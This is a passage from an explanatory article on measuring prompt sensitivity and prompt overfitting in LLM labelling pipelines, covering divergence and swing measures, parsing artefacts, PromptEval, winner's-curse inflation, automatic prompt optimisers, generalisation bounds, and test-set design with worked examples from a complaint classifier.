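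Errica and colleagues ran four models on five classification tasks with 30 rewordings each, and found almost no correlation between the two measures (−0.03) after excluding cases with very low sensitivity. They suggest reading the measures together. If rewording causes the same mistakes throughout a category, better instructions may fix them. If it causes different mistakes on similar texts, the model itself may be the problem.

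They also compared short prompts with prompts that described each label. On a task about whether a writer is committed to a statement, descriptions cut the sensitivity of Mixtral, an open model, from 0.203 to 0.013. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, descriptions raised Llama 3 70B's sensitivity from 0.157 to 0.213. Label descriptions may reduce sensitivity, but a project team has to test whether they do.

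Measuring sensitivity can show what to fix in a prompt. On TREC, a question-sorting task, the ten questions with the highest sensitivity under Llama 3 all concerned dates, such as "When was the telephone invented?" The reference labels put dates under "number", but the prompt didn't include this rule. Errica and colleagues added it in one sentence, and the correct answers to these questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. Because these questions were chosen for their extreme sensitivity, some improvement was likely after any change, but probably not one this large.

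#### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Changing the prompt can change a model's confidence a lot without changing the label it predicts. Jensen-Shannon divergence can detect this because it compares the label probabilities that each prompt produces. It equals the entropy of the average probability distribution across prompts minus the average entropy of the individual distributions.

Divergence measures how much the wording of a prompt changes the model's probabilities, while flip rate measures how often it changes the label. Suppose one prompt gives "complaint" a probability of 0.90 and another gives it 0.60. Both prompts produce the label "complaint", so the flip rate is zero, but the divergence is 0.091 bits. If the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, the label flips, but the divergence is only 0.001 bits. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which looks for ways to make models less dependent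 on wording, reports divergence alongside the worst, average and best scores across prompts.

| Measure | What it shows | Needs reference labels? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean pairwise agreement | How often two prompts give the same label | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha, Prompt Stability Score | Agreement beyond chance | No |
| Sensitivity | Which texts get different labels | No |
| Consistency | Whether texts in one category get the same mixture of labels | Yes |
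| Jensen-Shannon divergence | How far the label probabilities move | No, but it needs the probabilities |
| Swing in the share of texts flagged | Highest rate minus lowest rate | No |
| Swing in accuracy or F1 | Best score minus worst score | Yes |

### Swing grows with the number of prompts

Swing is easy to understand, but it depends on how many prompts the researcher tries. If prompt scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected swing is:

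| Prompts tried | Expected swing |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 |

The classifier is the same in all of these rows. The 26-point gap that Liu found over 20 wordings would probably have been smaller over five. A standard deviation doesn't grow with the number of wordings as the gap does, so it is better for comparing studies, but the gap still shows how badly an unlucky choice of wording could turn out.

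The share of texts that a classifier gets right under every prompt falls as prompts are added. A model with 90% accuracy that made independent mistakes on six paraphrases would be right on all six 53% of the time (0.9⁶). *FormInv*, a study of mathematical reasoning, reports consistency rates of 50–82% for nine models over about six paraphrases and attributes most of the spread between models to this compounding. The rates were about 9 points higher than independent mistakes would produce, because the failures clustered on particular problems.

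### Unreadable answers can pass for changed labels

If a model answers "This text is about the environment" when the parser expects the code 40, a naive comparison counts the answer as a changed label. This happened in Barrie and colleagues' test on which issue British voters thought was most important. The task looked very unstable until they removed the answers that didn't fit the format.

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, found the problem to be common in small models. They wrote five variants of each of 150 requests and gave them to five models at temperature 0. When the original request asked for a bare label or a single choice, the models often answered the variants in conversational prose. About 22% of the responses to these variants contained the correct label, and Liu and Meng classify the other 78% as having left the set of allowed answers. Because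 this split has no category for readable but wrong answers, the 78% may include some ordinary mistakes.

How researchers treat unreadable answers affects the result. Errica and colleagues count them as an extra label, so their sensitivity score includes parsing failures. Barrie and colleagues remove them, which may leave mostly the easier texts. Their package can also cut every run or set of paraphrases to the same number of texts, so that scores are based on equal amounts of data.

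The clearest approach is to report each type of failure separately. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) does this for six prompt wordings on six models answering maths questions. It reports the share of answers without the required box and the share in which the model copied the placeholder "ANSWER" instead of filling it in. Accuracy alone would have combined these two failures, which need different fixes.

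### Is prompt sensitivity mostly an artefact of scoring?

If parsing failures look like changed labels, some of the sensitivity in published studies may come from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of it does. They tested seven models on six question-answering benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They first scored the answers with conventional methods, which compared the probabilities of the answer options or matched the text by fixed rules, and then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

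On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the conventional method gave Gemma 2, a small open model, accuracies from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template. The standard deviation was 0.28, compared with 0.005 with the LLM judge. (Hua and colleagues reported a range of 0.17 with the judge, but 12 scores with that range can't have so small a standard deviation, so they probably meant 0.017.) The judge also made the ranking of four open models more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

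Conventional scoring can give rankings as stable as an LLM judge's, as it did on a set of maths problems where the rules accepted equivalent expressions (0.96 for both). An LLM judge can itself be sensitive to wording, so a better parser is the simpler fix when the answer must be one of a few labels.

The conclusion applies to average accuracy, and individual answers changed more. People checked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Across all six benchmarks, 73% of these questions got the same verdict, correct or incorrect, under every template. The figure was 52% for graduate-level science questions and highest, at 88%, for short factual questions. Roughly a quarter of the questions were therefore answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others, though Hua and colleagues read these numbers as evidence that templates matter little. In terms of the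 four-part split, they showed that the prompt effect was small after better scoring, but an interaction between questions and prompts remained.

*FAER* (2026) shows both effects in a single experiment. A model answered 512 questions with numeric answers under two prompts. A better parser raised measured accuracy on the saved answers to one prompt from 77.3% to 85.7%, but recovered only two answers to the other. The accuracy gap between the prompts was therefore at least 7 points with the old parser and less than a point with the new one. Yet the prompts produced different numbers for 80 questions (15.6%), even though the parser could read every answer. Of these questions, 27 were answered correctly only under one prompt and 31 only under the other, so the differences nearly cancelled out in overall accuracy.

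Scoring therefore explains much of the largest swings in accuracy, especially on older benchmarks with rigid rules. It doesn't explain label changes that remain when the parser can read every answer, such as those that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured. Instability caused by a bad parser is also a real problem for anyone running the classifier, because the pipeline returns the wrong labels.

### Estimating many prompts from few labels

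Testing 100 prompts on 1,000 messages takes 100,000 calls to the model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the scores of all the prompts from a small fraction of those calls. The method grew out of *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024), which used 100 carefully chosen questions from MMLU to estimate a model's accuracy on all 14,000 to within about 2%.

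Both methods use item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams in which some questions are harder than others. PromptEval gives each prompt a quality θ and each text a difficulty β, and models the probability of a correct label as:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

The user labels a small, balanced set of prompt-text pairs, fits θ and β to the results, and uses the formula to predict the results for the remaining pairs. A prompt's estimated score combines its observed and predicted results.

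With a budget of 2,000 calls in the complaint example, each prompt would label 20 messages and each message would go to two prompts. An accuracy of 90% measured on 20 messages has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so most of the apparent differences between prompts would be due to chance. PromptEval's model gives better estimates because it accounts for whether a prompt happened to get easy messages. It can also use descriptions of the prompts and texts, such as numerical summaries of their wording, so that results from one prompt help estimate the accuracy of similar prompts.

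On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates using about as many model evaluations as it takes to test two templates in full. They recommend reporting quantiles of that distribution. The median describes a typical prompt, the 95% quantile what an expert prompt writer might achieve, and the 5% quantile what an unskilled user might get. Unlike swing, these quantiles don't keep growing as the researcher adds prompts.

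PromptEval's formula has no interaction term between prompt and text, so a better prompt is better on every text. The formula can estimate how average accuracy varies between prompts, but not which texts will change label when the prompt changes. Two prompts with the same θ could disagree on many texts, as A and B do. The method also needs reference labels to mark each answer right or wrong, although the same formula could model whether a prompt flags a text, which would not require them.

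Later work has used small pilots to decide how to allocate the remaining calls. Messing estimated the variance of each part of the score on 30 MMLU questions, then compared allocations of the same budget. Asking each question three times under one prompt gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from the allocation the pilot recommended. Asking each question once under one prompt worked until the questions ran out, after which the error stopped falling. The recommended allocation then spread the remaining calls over more prompts, which roughly halved the error at the larger budgets.

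On the safety benchmark, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs of each combination reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. The best allocation depends on which prompts and judges are in the pilot, so Messing recommends the method as a diagnostic rather than a fixed rule.

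## How can a prompt overfit when the model is not trained?

Tuning a prompt does not change the model's parameters, but it can fit the prompt to accidents of the labelled texts used for tuning. When someone scores many prompts on one development set and keeps the best, its high score is partly due to luck. Editing a prompt to fix its mistakes may also add rules and examples that suit the development texts and few others. Selection mostly inflates the score, while narrow rules can make the prompt less accurate on new texts.

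### Keeping the best of 20 prompts

Suppose the phone company writes 20 prompts for its complaint classifier and scores them all on *n* development messages. Each prompt is right on 90% of messages in the long run, and any two disagree on a share *d* of them. There are only two labels, so when two prompts disagree, exactly one is right. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, the difference between two prompts' results on a message is 0 when they agree and +1 or −1 when they disagree. This difference has a variance of *d* per message, so the difference between the prompts' accuracies on *n* messages has a variance of *d* / *n*.

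An easy batch of messages raises all 20 scores together, which doesn't affect which prompt wins. Only the luck that belongs to each prompt separately matters. If that luck has variance σ² for each prompt, the difference between two prompts has variance 2σ², so σ² = *d* / 2*n*. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's score is therefore too high by about:

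inflation ≈ 1.87 × √(*d* / 2*n*)

With *d* = 0.08, as for prompts A and B in the first section, the inflation is 3.7 points on 100 messages and 1.2 points on 1,000. The winning prompt would score about 93.7% on the 100 messages and 90% on new ones. Using it does the company no harm, because it is as good as the other 19 prompts, but the score the company reports is too high.

| Share of messages on which two prompts disagree | 100 development texts | 300 | 1,000 |
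| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.9 points | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 8% | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 18% (independent errors) | 5.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Inflation grows slowly with the number of prompts. The factor of 1.87 falls to 1.16 for five prompts and rises to 2.51 for 100. With 100 messages and 8% disagreement, going from five prompts to 100 raises the inflation from 2.3 to 5.0 points.

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is rough for small development sets and slightly too high when accuracy is near 100%, because scores have little room to rise. It also assumes that all the prompts are equally accurate. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a version that drops this assumption. If *e* is the standard deviation of luck, √(*d* / 2*n*), and *s* is the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies, then:

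inflation ≈ 1.87 × *e*² / √(*s*² + *e*²)

If *e* and *s* are both 2 points, the winner scores 5.3 points above the average prompt. Half of that lead is real and half is luck. Trying many prompts helps when they really differ in quality, but the winner's score overstates the gain.

Under this formula, more sensitive classifiers are easier to overfit. If rewording flips four times as many labels, the inflation doubles. Random variation between runs can also inflate the score. The GPT-5.6 Sol judge described earlier changed 6.3% of its verdicts with an unchanged prompt. Running such a judge 20 times on 100 texts and reporting the best run would add about 3.3 points to its score. A team can estimate *d* before it has any reference labels by comparing the labels that its prompts produce. With more than two labels, this estimate is somewhat too high, because two prompts can disagree and both be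 wrong.

#### How large is the inflation in practice?

Hu and Tang had small, open Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over 20 rounds. In each round, the model saw four of its mistakes and wrote four new versions of the instruction. A program kept the best version if it beat the current one on a fixed set of selection texts. The mistakes came from a separate pool, so the selection texts could only affect which version was kept.

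The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (a finer version of TREC), sorting bank customers' queries by topic, and solving maths problems. With 16 selection texts, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 other texts. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On the bank queries, the runs with 16 texts had an apparent gain of 12.5 points, but the resulting prompts were 0.6 points worse than the starting instruction.

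Choosing once among four prompt versions gave results close to what the noise model predicts. When measured on 16 texts, only 1–51% of the winner's lead over the average version was real, depending on the task and LLM. The noise model is less accurate when rounds build on each other, because each new version has to beat a current version whose score was itself partly luck.

#### Two prompts that tied on 24 texts

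Small development sets can also hide real differences. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three GPT-5.5 Chat judges with different roles vote on whether some evidence supports a claim. An automatic optimiser rewrote their prompts, starting with the sceptic in one version and the domain expert in another. Both versions labelled 16 of 24 development texts correctly (66.7%), one more than the original prompts. On 120 new texts, the sceptic-first version scored 59.2% and the expert-first version 50.8%, compared with 53.3% for the original prompts. An 8-point difference amounts to two texts out of 24, so the development set was unlikely to reveal it.

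The sceptic-first version's test score may be inflated in the same way, because it was the best of the seven versions Ji tested. Its lead over the original was not significant after correcting for the seven comparisons, and repeated runs of the original prompts varied by about 3.3 points. But the sceptic-first version gained 5.0 points on a second set of 120 texts, close to the 5.8 points on the first, which suggests that much of the gain is real.

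#### An older warning

*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) raised the issue when GPT-3 was new. Researchers were reporting that models could learn a task from a handful of examples, but they had often used many more labelled texts to choose the prompt. Perez and colleagues tested how well one can choose a prompt using only the handful. They tested nine models on 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace, with about 12 prompts for each kind and five examples for choosing among them. To score a prompt, they hid one example at a time and checked how well the model predicted it from the other four.

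Prompts chosen this way were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best prompts, as identified with held-out data. For most model sizes, they beat a randomly chosen prompt only about 56% of the time. With the largest GPT-3, the method found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random guessing. Part of the accuracy gap may be inflation, because the "best" prompt was the one that scored highest on held-out data, and the test accuracies came from about 120 examples per kind of fact. The models are obsolete and the task was recalling facts rather than labelling, but choosing among a dozen prompts with five examples is still the same problem.

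### Rules that fit only the development texts

The other way a prompt can overfit is through repeated fixes. When the classifier mislabels a message, someone adds a sentence to the prompt to correct the error. After 30 such fixes, the prompt may be long and full of special cases, like the rule in the first section that treated any mention of a refund as a complaint. Few-shot examples can also cause overfitting by narrowing a category to the kinds of text they happen to show.

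Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, call this prompt distributional overfitting. They illustrate it with a task in which a model counts objects. "List each item in the input one by one" helps with any input, while a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables helps only when the input mentions tomatoes. They give each rule a scope from 0 to 1, which is its average relevance to the inputs that the prompt should handle, and define:

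inefficiency = length in tokens × (1 − average scope of the rules)

A 150-token prompt whose rules have an average scope of 0.9 has an inefficiency of 15, while a 600-token prompt with an average scope of 0.4 has an inefficiency of 360. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a long prompt has a low inefficiency if its rules are broad enough, and so does a prompt with a narrow rule if it is very short. Fu and colleagues use the measure as a guide and never calculate it, because a rule's scope can't be counted the way tokens can.

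Their method modifies an existing kind of optimiser, in which one language model reads another's mistakes and suggests changes to the prompt. It works in three steps:

1. A model sorts each suggestion into a general rule, a patch for one case, or a matter of style, and discards the last two. It also consults a list of earlier suggestions, because a rule that keeps coming up is more likely to be general.
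2. After each rewrite, a program checks whether the prompt has grown by more than a set amount, and a model judges whether its rules have become narrower.
3. If either has happened, the next rewrite comes with an instruction to shorten the prompt or generalise its rules, as long as the correction itself survives.

Fu and colleagues tuned prompts on easy puzzles and school maths problems, then tested them on harder puzzles and other maths sets. One puzzle, for example, asked where three objects end up after a series of swaps, and the test versions had five or seven objects. Across four small open models and six test sets, TextReg beat TextGrad, a standard optimiser, in 23 of 24 comparisons, by up to 11.8 points. Compared with a plain request to reason step by step, TextGrad's prompts did worse in 14 of the 24 cases and TextReg's did better in 21.

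All of these results come from reasoning benchmarks, not classification tasks. The prompts were also tuned on a different small model from the four used for testing, so some of the losses may come from fitting the prompts to that model as well as to a set of puzzles. *STEVE* (2026) describes the same pattern, also on reasoning tasks. Tuning a prompt on failed cases helped for one round, but many more rounds on hard cases alone lowered accuracy because the added instructions were too specific for ordinary problems.

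Labelling may also differ because narrow rules are often correct in a codebook. The sentence about dates that Errica and colleagues added to a question-sorting prompt was narrow, but it matched the annotators' own rule, so it will still hold for next year's questions. A better test than narrowness is whether the rule follows from the definition of the category or only from the development texts. For example, a rule that labels every mention of a refund as a complaint fails this test because it doesn't follow from the definition of a complaint.

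### Automatic prompt optimisation

An automatic prompt optimiser combines both routes to overfitting. A language model reads errors on labelled texts and rewrites the prompt, which encourages narrow rules. A program then scores the rewrites and keeps the best, which inflates the score. The optimiser can also try far more prompts than a person would.

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller OpenAI models on five benchmarks. In the 17 runs that changed the prompt, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the validation texts used to choose the prompt and by 5.2 points on the test texts, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. Almost none of it carried over on the one benchmark that is plainly a labelling task, deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law.

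Hu and Tang measured the same gap for GEPA, a widely used optimiser, using a small Qwen model to label the texts. The table compares each optimiser's gain on its own validation texts with its gain on separate texts.

| Task | Starting prompt | Validation texts | Gain on validation texts | Gain on separate texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o mini | Basic | 25 | +12.0 points | −2.0 |
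| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 mini | Basic | 25 | +20.0 | +2.0 |
| Question types, GEPA | Basic | 16 | +38.8 | +19.2 |
| Bank queries, GEPA | Basic | 16 | +18.8 | +1.2 |
| Question types, GEPA | Already tuned | 16 | +25.0 | +1.6 |
| Bank queries, GEPA | Already tuned | 16 | +25.0 | +4.1 |
| Question types, GEPA | Already tuned | 256 | +3.0 | +0.8 |
| Bank queries, GEPA | Already tuned | 256 | +3.7 | +1.9 |

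The hearsay test set has only 49 texts, so the changes of −2.0 and +2.0 points are one text each. For GPT-4o mini, that one-text change was the net result of eight texts switching from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong. Some of those 17 would have switched on a rerun with no changes. In ten further runs on the hearsay task with GPT-4o mini, test accuracy fell by more than 5 points on average.

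An inflated validation score doesn't always mean a bad prompt. GEPA improved question sorting by about 19 points however many validation texts it had, perhaps because a small set let it try many more prompts for the same cost. Another optimiser, MIPROv2, did choose worse prompts with a small set. Its prompts for question sorting gained 11.4 points on separate texts when it selected them with 256 texts, but 5.8 points when it used 16. Even when GEPA started from an already tuned prompt, its validation scores were still more than 20 points too high on both tasks with 16 validation texts.

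Optimising a prompt on a few hundred labelled texts doesn't guarantee a gain. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, gave an optimiser 100, 200 or 300 labelled texts for each of six benchmarks, using half to find errors and half to choose among rewrites. On 200 separate test texts per benchmark, the optimised prompts for GPT-4o mini averaged 74.1%, 74.3% and 74.0%, while the plain starting prompts averaged 74.5%. On the task closest to labelling, deciding whether an argument is fallacious, the starting prompt scored 78.0% and the optimised ones 75.0–77.5%. These differences could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show clear harm. The optimiser ran for only three rounds, and a longer search might have found better prompts.

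Tuning a prompt on less data can severely harm its performance. In *MAGE* (2026), the starting prompt scored 62.4%, while prompts that GEPA tuned from it on 30 examples scored 34.0%. The test had only 50 questions, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. *MAGE* attributes the drop to overfitting, though a rewrite that broke the answer format could also cause it.

Mitra and Mahmud also tested how much a prompt can overfit. The test score was 95.3% when the optimiser received the test texts and their labels as feedback, compared with 73.4% when it did not. A prompt can overfit texts without quoting them. In the normal runs, 16 of the 19 final prompts shared no eight-word sequence with the benchmark, and the other three shared only stock phrases.

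### The argument that prompts overfit very little

There is also a serious argument that prompts are unlikely to overfit. A neural network with millions of adjustable parameters can memorise its training data, but a prompt is a short piece of text, and the number of possible short texts is limited. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) turns this argument into a mathematical guarantee. Their slides for *Understanding prompt engineering does not require rethinking generalization* (2024) make the stronger claim that prompt engineering or a greedy search over tokens "will not overfit".

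One experiment used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. A CLIP classifier assigns each picture to the category whose short text description fits it best. To simulate excessive prompt tuning, a program built each description one token at a time, trying every token in a vocabulary of about 49,000 and keeping whichever gave the highest accuracy on the labelled pictures. On a set with ten categories, the resulting prompts misclassified 2.3% of the training pictures and 2.8% of the test pictures. With 100 categories, the figures were 14.2% and 18.0%.

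They then gave some of the training pictures random labels. Large neural networks can memorize random labels, scoring well on the training set and badly on new data. The prompts could not memorize them, and accuracy on the training and test pictures fell together as the share of random labels grew.

#### How the guarantee works

The simplest guarantee counts prompts. If a prompt has *L* tokens and the vocabulary has *V*, there are *V*ᴸ possible prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them satisfies:

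true error ≤ development error + √[(*L* log *V* + log(1/δ)) / 2*n*]

This treats "Is this message a complaint?" and a string of random tokens as equally likely choices, which wastes most of the allowance on prompts that nobody would write. Akinwande and colleagues therefore used a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee that lets the user give each prompt a probability *P* in advance. They took *P* from a language model, which gives natural sentences a much higher probability than gibberish:

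true error ≤ development error + √[(−log *P*(prompt) + log(*n*/δ) + 2) / (2*n* − 1)]

The probability must not depend on the development labels. The penalty is small for a prompt that was plausible before anyone saw those labels, and large for an odd or long one. The table shows the results of both formulas for a 50-token prompt, assuming a vocabulary of 50,000, δ = 0.05, and a language model that gives each token a probability of about 13.5% (a natural log of −2).

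| Development texts | Penalty when all prompts are equally likely | Penalty when natural prompts are likelier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 165 points | 74 points |
| 1,000 | 52 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 8 |

ImageNet has over a million training images in 1,000 categories. Hand-written prompts had a training error of 24.3% and a test error of 25.6% on it, and the bound guaranteed an error of at most 31.9%. That is very tight for deep learning, where many such bounds exceed 100%.

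The same formulas show why the guarantee is little help to a company with 100 labelled messages. A penalty of 74 points makes it almost uninformative. The guarantee also has to cover every prompt that anyone might choose, so the penalty is far larger than the typical inflation. For 20 prompts written in advance, the counting formula gives a penalty of 17 points on 100 texts, while the expected inflation at 8% disagreement is 3.7 points.

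Akinwande and colleagues' own results also show overfitting when data are scarce. With 20 training pictures per category, the prompts found by search misclassified 2.0% of training pictures and 13.8% of test pictures on the ten-category set, and 15.6% and 36.7% on the 100-category set. An exhaustive search on a small sample can therefore overfit by 12 to 21 percentage points, even when the prompts are short.

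#### A refinement for small samples

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to make the guarantee useful with a few hundred texts or fewer. They gave the language model a description of the task before calculating how likely the prompt was. After a line saying that the task is to detect hate speech, "Is this hate speech?" becomes a very predictable prompt, so its penalty shrinks. They also used an optimiser to search for prompts with the lowest guaranteed error instead of the lowest error on the tuning texts. The table shows three of the prompts, tested with Gemini 2.0 Flash on online comments. The guarantees hold with 90% probability, and Madras and colleagues recalculated them as if each prompt had been scored on 160 texts.

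| Prompt | Error on tuning texts | Test error | Guaranteed maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written: "Does this input contain hate speech?" | 17.5% | 14.5% | 64% |
| Tuned for accuracy: a long definition listing race, religion and other grounds | 8.7% | 14.1% | 95% |
| Tuned for the guarantee: "Is this hate speech?" | 13.1% | 11.2% | 47% |

The long prompt did best on the tuning texts but lost its advantage on new ones, as expected of a prompt fitted to a small sample. The differences in test error are small enough to be due to chance, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the short prompt is better. A guarantee that the error is at most 47% is also of little practical use for a yes-or-no task, since tossing a coin would give 50%. The guarantee is progress mainly because earlier methods couldn't guarantee anything with so little data.

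#### What the guarantees leave out

The guarantees hold only if future texts come from the same source as the development texts. They would have covered more messages from March, but not messages about the refund offer in June. Fu and colleagues' account is consistent with the guarantees because a prompt can do well on fresh texts of the same kind and fail on a different kind. The language model's probability also doesn't measure how narrow a rule is. "Treat any mention of a refund as a complaint" is ordinary English, so adding it would lower a prompt's probability only a little.

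They also assume that the underlying model never learned from the development texts. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check this for CLIP, whose training data are not public. The same uncertainty applies to most commercial language models on any public benchmark.

Prompt length also limits how far these results apply. The prompts that Akinwande and colleagues searched for had at most ten tokens per category, while an optimised prompt for a language model can run to hundreds, and few-shot examples add more. At the same average probability per token, a 500-token prompt would have a penalty of 71 points on 1,000 texts and more than 200 points on 100. The finding about random labels may not carry over either, because a page of instructions can list exceptions one by one, while a short description of a picture category has no room for them. The 95.3% that Mitra and Mahmud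 obtained by showing the test texts to the optimiser suggests that long prompts can memorise a lot.

Finally, the guarantees cover only overall error, so the company's classifier could meet a guarantee of at most 12% error without ever flagging a complaint.

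## Which evaluation designs show whether a labelling pipeline generalises?

A score on fresh texts from the same source shows whether tuning inflated the result, but not whether the pipeline will work next year, on another kind of text or after a model update. Each of those changes needs a separate test that keeps the rest of the set-up fixed.

| What the tester replaces | What a drop reveals | What the test cannot show |
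| --- | --- | --- |
| The texts, with fresh ones from the same source | Luck inflated the development score, or some rules fit only the development texts | Whether the pipeline works on other kinds of text |
| The prompt, with equivalent prompts | The score depends on one wording | Whether the classifier applies the definition that all the wordings share |
| The few-shot examples, with another set from the same pool | The score depends on those particular examples | Whether the whole pool gives a lopsided picture of the category |
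| The texts, with ones from a new source, period or language | The pipeline suits its original setting better | Whether harder texts, a different mix of labels or new annotators caused the drop |
| The model, with a new version | The prompt suited the old version better | How well the new version would do with a prompt written for it |
| The prompt writer or the development sample, with a full rerun | The result depends on who tuned the prompt, or on which texts | Which step of the procedure made the difference |

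### Fresh texts from the same source

Fang and colleagues recommend dividing the labelled texts into three parts and using each part for one step:

1. **Explore** (10–20% of the texts). The researcher reads the classifier's errors and rewrites the prompt freely. Overfitting does no harm here, because no reported score comes from these texts. The step ends with a list of candidate prompts.
2. **Select** (40–60%). The researcher runs every candidate on the same texts and keeps the best one. After seeing these scores, nobody edits a prompt.
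3. **Evaluate** (20–30%). The researcher runs the chosen prompt on texts that played no part in the earlier steps, and reports that score.

The phone company could use 150 of its 1,000 messages to explore, 550 to select and 300 to evaluate. The winner's score on the 550 is inflated, as the previous section explained. The ban on late edits matters because adding a rule after reading the errors on those 550 messages turns them into more exploration data.

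Fang and colleagues also advise deciding in advance how much agreement with the human labels the project needs, based on what the labels are for, so that the team has a reason to stop editing.

A prompt may score lower on the test set than on the development set by chance, or because the test messages are harder. If it scores 94% on 100 development messages and 90% on 200 test messages, the 4-point gap is within the margin of error of about 6 points. Scoring a plain prompt, written before anyone saw a label, on both sets reduces both problems. If the plain prompt scores 89% each time, the tuned prompt's lead has fallen from 5 points to 1, which suggests overfitting. If the plain prompt's score also falls by 4 points, the test messages are probably just harder.

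#### How test texts leak into development

A few-shot example taken from the test set puts a test text and its label into the prompt, so the classifier can copy the answer when it labels that text. Fang and colleagues therefore advise drawing examples only from the development texts. A program that retrieves similar labelled texts for each new text needs the same restriction.

Near-duplicates cause a less obvious leak. When a phone mast fails, dozens of customers may send almost the same message. A random split puts some of these messages in the development set and some in the test set, so a rule that fits the outage seems to work on new messages. If 60 of 300 test messages are near-copies, and the classifier labels 98% of them correctly but only 88% of the others, it scores 90% overall. The company can avoid this by keeping all messages about one incident or from one customer on the same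 side of the split. The effect can be large, as Mishra and colleagues found when they excluded examples from the test sentence's own manifesto.

Correcting the reference labels can also inflate a score. Rechecking texts where the classifier and the human label differ is a sensible way to find annotators' mistakes. But if the team rechecks only those texts in the test set, corrections can raise the score but never lower it, and the team misses texts where the classifier and the annotator made the same mistake. Rechecking a random sample of all the test texts avoids this.

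Finally, Fang and colleagues warn against publishing labelled data before the experiment ends, because a later model may learn from them.

#### How many labelled texts are enough?

The margin of error on a rate *p* measured on *n* texts, at the usual 95% level, is about:

margin = 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

For recall, *n* is the number of complaints in the test set. A test set of 200 random messages contains about 24 complaints, so a measured recall of 0.50 has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25 / 24), or about 20 percentage points. The true recall could plausibly be as low as 0.30 or as high as 0.70.

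| Random test messages | Complaints among them | Margin on accuracy of 0.90 | Margin on recall of 0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 24 | ±4.2 points | ±20 points |
| 800 | 96 | ±2.1 | ±10 |
| 1,000 | 120 | ±1.9 | ±9 |
| 3,200 | 384 | ±1.0 | ±5 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many texts. The margin is wider within subgroups. If 12 of the 24 complaints came by email and 12 by chat, recall for each channel would have a margin of about 28 points. Fang and colleagues advise sampling enough texts from each period or source that the study will compare.

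They also recommend a test set with a similar number of texts in each category. Such a set measures recall well, but it distorts precision. Take 100 complaints and 100 other messages, and a classifier with the recall of 0.50 and the false alarm rate of 4.5% from the first section. It flags 50 complaints and about 5 other messages, so its precision looks like 92%. In the real stream, where only 12% of messages are complaints, its precision is 60%. The company can correct for this by weighting each group by its real share:

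precision = (0.12 × 0.50) / (0.12 × 0.50 + 0.88 × 0.045) ≈ 0.60

Finding those 100 complaints also means reading about 830 random messages. Searching only the messages that the classifier has flagged makes recall look perfect, because the complaints it missed never enter the test set.

#### Comparing two prompts on the same texts

Two prompts should always label the same test texts, so that the comparison depends only on the texts where their results differ. Suppose a new prompt corrects 11 of the old prompt's errors on 200 messages and makes 5 new ones, raising accuracy from 90% to 93%. McNemar's test uses only these 16 messages. If corrections and new errors were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would occur 21% of the time, so the gain could easily be chance.

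With the same proportions on 800 messages, the split would be 44 to 20, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.4% of the time. The separate margins of error for the two accuracies would still overlap (88–92% and 91–95%), so a team that only checked for overlap would miss a real improvement.

The number of texts needed depends on how often the prompts disagree. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between prompts that disagree on a share *d* of texts, it is roughly:

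*n* ≈ 7.85 × *d* / δ²

If the prompts disagree on 8% of messages, a 3-point difference takes about 700 messages and a 1-point difference about 6,300.

To compare two prompts, people only need to label messages on which the prompts disagree. Suppose the company runs both prompts on 10,000 unlabelled messages and they disagree on 600. People label a random 200 of the 600, and the new prompt is right on 120 of them, or 60%. With only two possible labels, the old prompt is right on the other 40%, so the new one is more accurate by 0.06 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 1.2 points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points. Getting the same margin by labelling messages chosen at random from all 10,000 would take about 3,500 labels. This method measures the difference in accuracy between the two prompts but not the accuracy of either.

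#### Nested cross-validation for small samples

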